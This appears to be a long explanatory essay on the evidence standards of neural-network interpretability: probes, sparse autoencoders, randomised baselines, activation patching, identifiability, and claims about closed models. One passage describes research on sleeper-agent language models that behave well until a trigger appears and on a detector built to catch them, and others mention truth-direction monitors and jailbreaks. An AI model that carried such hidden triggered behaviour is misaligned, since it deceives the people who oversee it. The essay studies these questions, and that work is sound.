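Suppose a layer has two units and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and they also equal 5 times the third. The z's add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the second has the lower penalty. People hope that directions chosen in this way will each stand for one concept, unlike the single unit that fires for cat heads, car bodies and bees. But these activations could also have come from two separate features that happened to occur together in the ratio 3 to 4. The activations fit both accounts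 equally well, and the method selects the single direction only because of the penalty.

This is a problem of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable when the available evidence supports it and rules out incompatible ones. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same kind of autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, often fewer than half of the directions recur. Frequent and semantically clear directions tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a great deal. Some researchers now retrain the language model together with the autoencoder and force the directions to be nearly perpendicular, which makes the decomposition easier to identify uniquely. The result then describes the retrained model and may not hold for the original.

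Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand. A typical one for a layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 units per layer, contains 73,728 directions. Researchers therefore collect the texts that activate a direction most strongly and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. Another language model then uses the description to predict which of a new set of texts activate the direction. If it predicts well, the direction counts as interpretable.

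### Random transformers and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure on randomised networks. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each. The first version was the ordinary trained model. The second had all its weights replaced with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. The third kept the trained word vectors but was otherwise randomised in the same way. The fourth was the model before any training. In the fifth, the control, the model was trained but each word received a new random vector every time it occurred.

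Descriptions of directions from the random networks predicted those directions' activity about as well as the trained model's descriptions did for its own, especially for the larger models. Only the control fell to around chance. This fits the explanation for the probes. A random network keeps words distinguishable as long as each word always has the same vector, and a dictionary can then pick the words out. The control removes that consistency, which leaves no pattern to describe.

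Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the directions when they measured how widely each one's activity was spread over different words. In the random networks, directions tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained network, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers dealt with more abstract features. A description such as "fires on the word 'March'" can fit a direction very well and earn a high score, but it gives no reason to think that the network has learned anything about months.

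Two other findings favour the method. Trenton Bricken and colleagues, who popularised sparse autoencoders in 2023, found that the description scores did separate trained from random networks when the network had only one layer. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language. A rare word such as "serendipitous" has a distinct meaning, so the input already has the kind of structure that an autoencoder is designed to extract. A useful chess concept such as the knight fork need not appear in the input in that form. If this is right, the failure in language comes from a test that is too easy, and harder tests may still support some of the directions.

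In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They first used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of the four found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best found 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using mostly the wrong directions.

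They then trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, with three handicapped versions for comparison. In one, the dictionary consisted of random directions that training could not change. Another allowed each direction to move only a limited distance from its random starting point. In the last, random weights fixed the pattern of inputs that would activate each direction. These are the averages over three runs for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer:

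| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the single best direction | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Success at targeted edits of the model's facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In the second row, where guessing would give 0.50, a dictionary of random directions does almost as well as a trained one, again because so many directions are tested. Among 73,728 directions, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

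Korznikov and colleagues also found that descriptions for the directions kept near their random start scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because those directions could still change a good deal during training. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A direction at that limit is 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and the learned part is large enough to represent a concept. When activation patterns were random, so that training could not affect what a direction responded to, only about 30 per cent of the directions scored above 0.7.

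The fully trained autoencoders also did significantly better than the handicapped ones in all 30 comparisons of how much variation they reproduced, in 21 of 30 for the probes and in 20 of 30 for the edits. Training therefore helps, but less than most people would have guessed. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and explicitly not as a rejection of the method. This seems right, because the flaws in the standard measures make a high score poor evidence that a direction is real but aren't evidence that it is not.

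A direction that is real in one setting may mislead in another. *The Dead Salmons* cites several groups, including Kantamneni and colleagues in a 2025 study of probes built on autoencoders, for the finding that these directions often generalise poorly. Lee and colleagues give an example from 2024, in which Connor Kissane and colleagues used text formatted as chat to identify a direction for refusing requests. The direction failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. Anyone who had labelled it "refusal" and used it as a monitor would have needed to know which kind of text the model was processing.

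### Saliency maps and concept activation vectors

Saliency maps, an older method, have a similar weakness. A saliency map colours the pixels of an image according to how much they matter to the network's output, usually by measuring how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image networks with random ones and found that some kinds of map still looked plausible. A map that outlines a bird tends to persuade people because they would have looked at the bird themselves, but the outline is already in the photograph, so a method can trace it even if the network is untrained.

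Concept activation vectors are closer to probes. A researcher collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with a set of other pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights give a direction for "striped", and the researcher measures how much the output for "zebra" changes as the activations move along it. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method connects the direction to an output. But the direction still depends on which pictures the researcher chose. If most of the striped pictures show animals and the others show furniture, the vector for "striped" will be partly a vector for "animal". Later studies also found inconsistent explanations and high variance.

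### Is there a direction for truth?

No probing result matters more to people who worry about dishonest AI than the claim that language models hold a readable direction for truth. If they do, a monitor could compare what a model says with what it represents as true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that a classifier could often tell true from false sentences by a model's hidden activations. Collin Burns and colleagues had gone further in 2022 by finding a direction without any labels at all. Their method shows the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and turns the position of each version along a candidate direction into a probability, p₁ and p₂. It then looks for the direction that minimises

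(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, because exactly one of the answers is true. The second penalizes the trivial solution of giving 0.5 to both. It equals 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

Truth is one property that behaves like this, but there are others. If the prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is "yes", then "agrees with Alice" is also true of exactly one version and can score just as well. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made this objection in 2023. They proved that the formula does not identify knowledge, in the sense of "identify" used for autoencoders above, and showed in experiments that the method could instead detect a stated opinion or an irrelevant word in the prompt.

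Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who require beliefs to be coherent, among other things, objected in the same year that probes trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". An invented example with two units shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. One unit outputs t and the other outputs t × n. A probe that adds the two outputs is always right on plain sentences, where they are equal, but it gets zero for every negated sentence, because they cancel out. Lennart Bürger and colleagues argued in 2024 that real models contain a similar pair of directions, one that follows truth and another that reverses with negation. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can learn to ignore the direction that reverses.

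Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark provided the best support for the claim. They trained probes on simple factual statements and found that the resulting directions also worked on statements about other subjects. When they shifted the model's activations along these directions, the model treated false statements as true and true statements as false. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still cite this work as an example of how an intervention can support a probe's result. They also advise against judging a model's safety from probe results alone, and warn that a direction found on one kind of text may not work on another.

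There is good evidence that some models have directions that separate true from false on short, uncontroversial statements, and that these directions affect what the models do. This evidence falls well short of showing that a direction represents truth in general, across negation, arithmetic, fiction, disputed opinion and a model's statements about its own plans. A direction that represented whether a statement was widely asserted in the training text would produce much the same readings on the sentences researchers usually test, because they choose sentences whose truth nobody disputes.

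A detector can work even when it is unclear what its direction represents. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt that gave the year as 2024. They took the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and used it as a direction. The detector was built without using the trigger, yet given a random pair of one dangerous and one safe case, it would have scored the dangerous one higher more than 99 per cent of the time. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector is useful on these models, but its success is weak evidence that the direction represents danger, because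 a direction with a different meaning might have worked too.

### Choosing what to randomise

"Compare it with a random network" is good advice but incomplete, because researchers can randomise different things, and each comparison excludes a different explanation.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Network and inputs | The probe is fitting noise |
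| Control task | Network and inputs | The probe is memorising words |
| All weights random | Design of the network | The input and the design are enough |
| Random layers above trained word vectors | Word vectors | The information came in with the words |
| One block of layers random | All other weights | That block contributed nothing |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Everything a linear probe can read from the layer | The choice of single units is arbitrary |
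| Partly trained network | Design and early learning | The property was there before later training |
| Random dictionary | The trained network | The size of the dictionary explains the match |

Rotating a layer's activations mixes its units together, much as turning a map mixes east with north. A linear probe can undo the rotation by changing its weights, so its accuracy stays the same and the comparison is uninformative. The rotation is well suited, however, to testing a claim that a particular unit, such as unit 212, responds to electric charge. If one of the rotated units tracks charge just as closely, unit 212 has no special connection to it.

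The computation required is rarely a good reason to leave these comparisons out. *The Dead Salmons* points out that researchers can run them on an already trained network without retraining it, and that shuffling labels, rotating activations or randomising one block takes very little computation. Closed models are the exception, because outsiders can't randomise weights they don't have.

Several findings pass at least one of these tests: the part-of-speech information in BERT's middle layers, the small gain in information about location in Pythia's last layers, and the way features in trained networks respond to a wider range of words in deeper layers. All of them are claims about how much training added to a network, which are more modest than the claim that "the model has a map of the world". They also still have competing explanations. For example, comparison with a random network can't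 show whether a unit responds to doctors or to men, because training could have produced either response. Only well-chosen inputs can distinguish the two.

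## Evidence from changing a network's internal states

A researcher can test whether a network relies on a unit by changing the unit's activation and observing the output. Unlike a probe, this kind of intervention can show whether the rest of the network uses the information in the unit. But networks often have several ways to reach the same answer, and an intervention can produce the expected output by a route the network doesn't normally take.

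### Removing a state and copying one in

An ablation removes a unit, a direction or a larger component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the network then does much worse at a task, it depended on that component. However, zero is not always neutral. The basketball unit's normal activation for a traffic cone is 0, so setting it to 0 for a basketball gives later layers the value they would get for a cone.

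Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had in another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activations of one component.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum sentence, but replace that component's activations with the saved ones and let the later layers continue from there.
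3. See whether the model now outputs "Paris".

If it does, the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

Patching can confirm that the number of cats doesn't affect the output of the car counter described earlier, although a probe can read that number from the counter's two units. Copying both units' activations from a picture of one car and one cat into the run for a picture of just one car leaves the output at 1. Ablating either unit would change the output but wouldn't show what the network uses the unit for.

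An intervention also doesn't settle what an internal state represents. In the translation model whose training text mentioned men only as doctors, raising the neuron's activation would produce the masculine "el" whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Position*. If changing some activations makes a chatbot refuse more requests, researchers may conclude that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Lee and colleagues add that many interventions alter several behaviours at once and affect similar inputs differently.

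### When removing a part changes nothing

Suppose a network's output is max(a, b), where a and b are the activations of two units, and both are 1. Ablating either unit by setting its activation to 0 leaves the output at 1. Someone who ablates one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters, although ablating both changes the output to 0.

The opposite happens if the output is min(a, b), the smaller of the two. The table compares the two networks when a researcher removes activations from a run where both units are 1 or copies them into a run where both are 0.

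| Intervention | Output if max(a, b) | Output if min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 1 and 1, remove a | 1 | 0 |
| Start at 1 and 1, remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Start at 0 and 0, copy in a = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Start at 0 and 0, copy in both | 1 | 1 |

Removing a unit tests whether it is necessary, and copying it in tests whether it is sufficient. Each unit in the first network is sufficient but not necessary, while each unit in the second is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would misjudge one of the networks. The first network is also a problem for Freiesleben's condition that removing a part must change the concept's role in the predictions, because units a and b both fail it even if each detects cats perfectly.

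Testing units in pairs would work in this example, but a layer of 768 units has 294,528 pairs and about 75 million groups of three. Nobody knows in advance how many copies of a piece of information a network holds.

A network can also compensate for a missing part. Suppose *t* is 1 when a cat is present, unit *a* copies *t*, a later unit computes *c* = max(0, *t* − *a*), and the output is *a* + *c*. In a normal run with a cat, *a* is 1, *c* is 0 and the output is 1. If a researcher removes *a*, *c* rises to 1 and the output doesn't change. The researcher could wrongly conclude that *a* is unused, even though it supplied the whole output in the normal run. Recordings of normal runs could also make *c* seem unused, because it is always 0. Removing *a* while holding *c* at 0 reveals the compensation, because the output then falls to 0.

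In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported compensation of this general kind in language models and called it the hydra effect. As Makelov and colleagues describe it, when a researcher removes a component, later components that are normally inactive take over. If removing a component changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the component has no function.

### The dispute over subspace patching

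Information is often spread over many units, so researchers would like to patch a single direction and leave the rest of the layer alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is how far a run's activations extend along it, the patch is

new activations = old activations + (p from the other run − p from this run) · v

Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such directions by training. It adjusts v until patching along v changes the model's outputs as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

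Makelov and colleagues argue that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. They demonstrate this with a small network that copies its input. Given an input x, its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect it but is always 0, so only h₃ carries the input to the output.

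Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as in a normal run with x = 5, although neither h₁ nor h₂ carries the input to the output in a normal run. The two runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, and the patch moves part of that difference into h₂, where it affects the output. Copying both h₁ and h₂ in full would give (5, 0, 1), and the output would stay at 1.

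They report the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how the model does this. Some components signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later components use this signal to copy the other name. A layer of 3,072 ordinary units lies between these two groups, and Wang and colleagues attributed no significant role to it. Because these units feed only 768 outputs, at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations have no effect on anything later.

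Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name position in this layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then removed each direction's disconnected part, which cannot affect the output, and tested the directions again.

| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Predictions that flipped |
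|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the log odds of the right name over the wrong one, so a fall of more than 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. In the layer of ordinary units, patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, as in the small network. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as genuine.

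The developers of distributed alignment search replied within months. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that a direction which flips 4.2 per cent of predictions is a failure to find anything, because the method often achieves much more (around 85 per cent in one of the developers' own studies). It also questions the measure based on odds, which falls by about 50 per cent if a model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, although the prediction stays the same. This is a fair warning about models that are nearly undecided, but GPT-2's average odds were about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent fall in the measure would reduce them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three with an effect this large would reliably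 change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also claim that the check for disconnected parts rejects even h₃, the direction everyone accepts in the small network. Without its disconnected part, h₃ becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and this one is shorter. Correcting the length gives 5, so h₃ passes, although a footnote in the reply says the correction would make the shortfall larger. The disputed direction also passes, because the network has a single output and removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the network built to illustrate the problem.

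This supports the reply's broader point that whether a direction counts as an illusion depends partly on how one describes the network. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can put the disputed direction in the place of h₃. They answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix units from different components, which they consider much less natural.

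Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful patch doesn't prove that the network uses the patched direction in normal runs. Wu and colleagues showed that the evidence from real models was weaker than the word "illusion" implies, especially in a second experiment, on factual recall. That experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it couldn't show that the direction would work for others. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got about the same results, 4 per cent for the ordinary units and 70 per cent for the residual stream. Whether "illusion" is the right label depends on the purpose. An engineer who only wants to steer the output can use a normally inactive pathway, but that pathway doesn't explain the model's ordinary answers.

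### Two ways for evidence to fall short

The problem of identifiability, which came up with sparse autoencoders, underlies these difficulties. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces failures of identifiability to two sources. One is underspecification, where the evidence constrains the explanation too little. The translation neuron is an example, since sentences in which all doctors are men fit both readings of the neuron. The other is overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the same behaviour, as a and b are in max(a, b).

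A common way to test a circuit is to remove everything else from the network and see whether the behaviour remains. In the network that computes max(a, b), the circuit with only a passes this test whenever a and b are equal, and so does the circuit with only b. Testing more inputs of the same sort won't show which circuit is correct, because the network contains both. For the translation neuron, by contrast, a few sentences about female doctors would be enough to show which explanation is correct.

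Evidence can also narrow the choice to a group of explanations without singling out one, which Joshi and colleagues call identifying an explanation up to an equivalence class. If two explanations differ only in how they number the units, nobody needs to choose between them. The choice matters when the explanations differ on something a person wants to know. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

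### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how large such a group can be, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which logical steps, such as AND and OR, the network carries out and which units carry them out. Two explanations counted as incompatible if they included different steps or placed the same steps in different parts of the network.

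In the hand-built network for coloured shapes, the hidden unit h₁ can be read in two ways. It counts how many of the properties "red" and "cylinder" are present, so it outputs 0, 1 or 2. If "on" means any value above 0.5, the unit computes "red OR cylinder". If "on" means any value above 1.5, it computes "red AND cylinder". Only the first reading works in this network, because the other hidden unit already computes AND, and two copies of AND can't distinguish a blue box from a red one. With more units and layers, many combinations of readings can work.

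Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, then for consistent interpretations of the units in each circuit. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They then tried the opposite order, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that match it. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the algorithm and the network give the same output after the researcher changes an intermediate step in the algorithm and makes the corresponding patch in the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 placements that scored 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

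As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent did under the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

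The totals are too low in one way, because the comparison of sizes covered only circuits that left out a good part of the network, and presumably too high in another, because adding an idle unit to a circuit makes a new circuit. Still, choosing only the sparsest circuits left more than one. Méloux and colleagues admit that large language models might not have this problem, but they say that anyone who thinks so has to show why. That seems right, since the totals rose with network size and the tests used to judge explanations are the same for a larger model.

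### When the mapping does the work

Those searches allowed only simple correspondences between units and logical steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens without this restriction. A researcher can recode a layer's activations, patch part of the recoded version, and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as the recoding. Causal abstraction, the general definition of a match between an algorithm and a network, permits any reversible recoding.

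With unrestricted recodings, any algorithm for a task provably matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Different inputs must produce different activations in each layer, and every output must be reachable from some activations in every layer. The network must also have enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

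The reason is that, if every input leaves its own distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated recoding can identify the input, compute the algorithm's step and store the result in the part to be patched. After the patch, it can supply activations that make the network produce the answer the algorithm requires. The match is then perfect even though the recoding, rather than the network, performed the algorithm's step.

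The experiments show that this problem also occurs in practice. In one, a small network compared two pairs of items and reported whether both pairs matched or both differed. With linear recodings, the match to the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the separate comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. With a non-linear recoding, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the comparisons no longer seemed easier to find in the earlier ones. Even a network with random weights reached a match of over 80 per cent.

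The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and the task was to complete sentences with the right name. Only the two largest sizes learned the task, but a non-linear recoding matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. The untrained models couldn't do the task at all, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

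Two other results limit the conclusion. The match was poor when the test sentences used names that were not in the recoding's training data, so the recoding had apparently learned about particular names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect recoding exists, but it may not always be easy to find. In the task with pairs, no recoding got far above 50 per cent for an algorithm that begins by copying the first item. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their recoding network was too small.

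### Narrowing the choice

An obvious reply is to allow only linear recodings. In the largest Pythia model, the match under linear recodings improved during training as the model got better at the task, whereas the match under the most powerful recoding was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the linear assumption look attractive, but they can't justify it formally, and the linear match was sometimes better than the model's own performance. Researchers who allow only linear recodings also miss any information that the network encodes non-linearly, and there is good evidence that some concepts are encoded that way. Nor can they use the method to test the linear assumption, because it is built in.

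The restriction doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. The disputed direction in GPT-2 was linear, and the many explanations of the XOR network used nothing more complicated than cut-offs on the units' activations. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always leave just one. For example, "a produces the output" and "b produces the output" are equally simple explanations of max(a, b).

Richer interventions help more with overdetermination. Removing *a* from the whole network refutes the claim that only *a* matters, and removing both units shows that they matter together. For the network with a backup unit, the researcher has to remove one part while holding another fixed. *The Dead Salmons* points out that when some explanation answers every question exactly, dropping questions can't reduce the number of explanations that do so. Researchers therefore can't make an explanation unique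 by asking fewer questions.

Wu and colleagues' work on GPT-2 shows that testing parts of a network only one at a time can miss a signal they carry. The attention component that adds most of the name-position signal has 12 parts, called heads. Patching a direction in any single head flipped none of the predictions, and patching the two most important heads together flipped fewer than 20 per cent.

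Such tests take more work, and nobody knows in advance which combinations will separate the remaining explanations. They can also put a network into states that never occur in normal use. The hand-built network for coloured shapes has the output 1 − h₁ + 2h₂. For a blue box both hidden units are 0, and for a red cylinder h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1. Copying only h₁ from the cylinder into the run for the box gives an output of −1, which no real shape produces. After the patch, h₁ indicates that two properties are present, while h₂ indicates that they are not both present. The output shows how the network responds to this patch, but it is a poor guide to how the network handles real shapes.

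### Networks whose algorithm is known

Networks with hand-chosen weights are useful for checking methods because the person who chose the weights knows what the units compute. If a method finds parts that aren't there, the mistake is easy to spot, though it would be hard to detect in a trained network.

Even when researchers know a network's algorithm, they can still disagree about what it represents. Makelov and colleagues agree with Wu and colleagues about every weight in the three-unit network, but the two groups disagree about whether one direction is an illusion. The weights determine what each patch will do but not what should count as a representation, so researchers have to decide that before the test.

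These checks are also less realistic than tests on trained networks. A hand-built network usually does one task with a few tidy parts, while a trained one may have redundant routes, backups and units with several roles. The sentences with two names are a useful compromise because GPT-2 was trained normally and researchers had already studied in detail how it does this task. Makelov and colleagues therefore had independent grounds for suspecting one direction and trusting another. But that earlier work also relied on interventions, so it is a weaker standard than a hand-written program.

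### Explanations as surrogate models

The remaining reply is to stop looking for a single true explanation. *The Dead Salmons* proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model used to answer questions about the network. The researcher specifies the questions, the form the surrogate may take, and how to measure its errors. For max(a, b), the surrogate "the output equals a" is correct on every normal run in which the two units agree. It stays correct if someone removes b, but is wrong if someone removes a. That error counts against the surrogate only if someone needs to know what happens without a.

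This makes disagreements easier to state and allows for several useful explanations. If the chosen questions can't distinguish between them, Méloux and colleagues ask researchers in *The Dead Salmons* to report them all instead of picking one arbitrarily. They also consider it reasonable to judge an explanation by how well it supports prediction and control.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without thinking that only one of these levels is real. Similarly, sparse autoencoders find fewer, broader features or more, finer ones depending on the researcher's settings, and both may be useful for different purposes.

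This is persuasive for explanations at different levels, such as describing an animal in terms of its cells or its organs, but it doesn't cover the results for XOR. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. Those explanations conflict over which units do which job, and a unit can't be the only route to the output and also play no part in it.

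The surrogate view therefore gives up the claim that the network works as the explanation describes, which can cause practical problems. An engineer might find a circuit that is sufficient for a harmful behaviour and remove it, but the behaviour will continue if the network contains a second sufficient circuit. The engineer's surrogate may have predicted the network's normal outputs perfectly, but the engineer never tested it on what the network does without the first circuit.

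## Claims about models whose weights are secret

Outsiders usually can't test claims about the internal states of a closed model, one whose developer withholds the weights. They can send the model text and read its replies, but probing requires reading its activations, and patching requires changing them. Only the developer, or people the developer gives access to, can repeat a probe result.

### What each kind of access allows

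| Access | What an outsider can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test whether the model behaves as a claim predicts | Which units or directions produce the behaviour |
| Activations | Train probes and sparse autoencoders, with shuffled labels and control tasks for comparison | Whether the network uses what a probe finds |
| Activations and the right to change them | Ablate, patch and steer | How the state came about |
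| All the weights | Do all of the above, and randomise any part of the network | Why training produced these weights |
| Training data | See which properties always occurred together | What the network made of them |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) | See when a direction appeared | What would have happened with other data |

The translation model in the earlier example might be biased about doctors. An outsider who can see only its outputs can test for this by submitting sentences about female doctors and checking whether it still writes "el", which may be all a hospital needs to know. To find out what one neuron responds to, the outsider has to record that neuron on the same sentences. The training data would help the outsider choose which sentences to write, by showing that it included no female doctors.

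A model's outputs can count against a claim about its internal states if the claim predicts behaviour that doesn't occur. They rarely confirm such a claim, because many internal arrangements produce the same outputs.

### The Golden Gate Bridge direction

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction in Claude, the company's language model, that they labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model became fixated on the bridge when Templeton's team strengthened the direction.

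The fixation is good evidence that the direction can push the model towards talking about the bridge. It doesn't show that Claude relies on the direction when it mentions the bridge in an ordinary conversation, since an intervention can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. It also doesn't show that the direction is inactive on text about other bridges, or about San Francisco in general. Someone with the weights could test the first by removing the direction and asking about the bridge, and the second by recording the direction's activity on texts about the Brooklyn Bridge. Everyone else has to rely on Anthropic for such results.

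### A global workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reported that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words, hold in mind on request and reason with, while most of its processing goes on without them. The paper compares this set to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. It takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the key ones repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and some analyses run on Opus 4.6. Anthropic has not released the weights of any of these models.

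Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every layer and every token in the model's vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one), it finds a direction in the residual stream. Pushing the activations slightly along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later in the text, on average over a thousand prompts. In symbols,

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

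where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last one. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and passing the result through the model's own output step gives a ranked list of words.

Averaging over prompts separates what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in a single prompt. Suppose a push along one direction raises the score for "spider" at a rate of 3 in one prompt and 1 in another. The average is 2, so the lens associates the direction with "spider". A direction with rates of 4 and −4 averages zero, so the lens does not associate it with "spider", although its effect is stronger in both prompts.

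Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the combinations of a few such directions, usually 25 at most. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The clearest experiment uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8", and in the middle layers the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activations' coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the answer became "6". Over 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the answer matching the new step 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5.

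Swapping the hidden steps took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. Both swaps should work at the same depth if the "spider" direction simply contains a little of "8", so the result counts against that explanation.

In a further experiment, the researchers found directions without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same hidden step. They then split each direction into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed 61 per cent of 90 answers as expected. Swapping the rest changed 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values. The same kind of test also reveals a backup unit, and it is considerably better evidence than a single successful patch.

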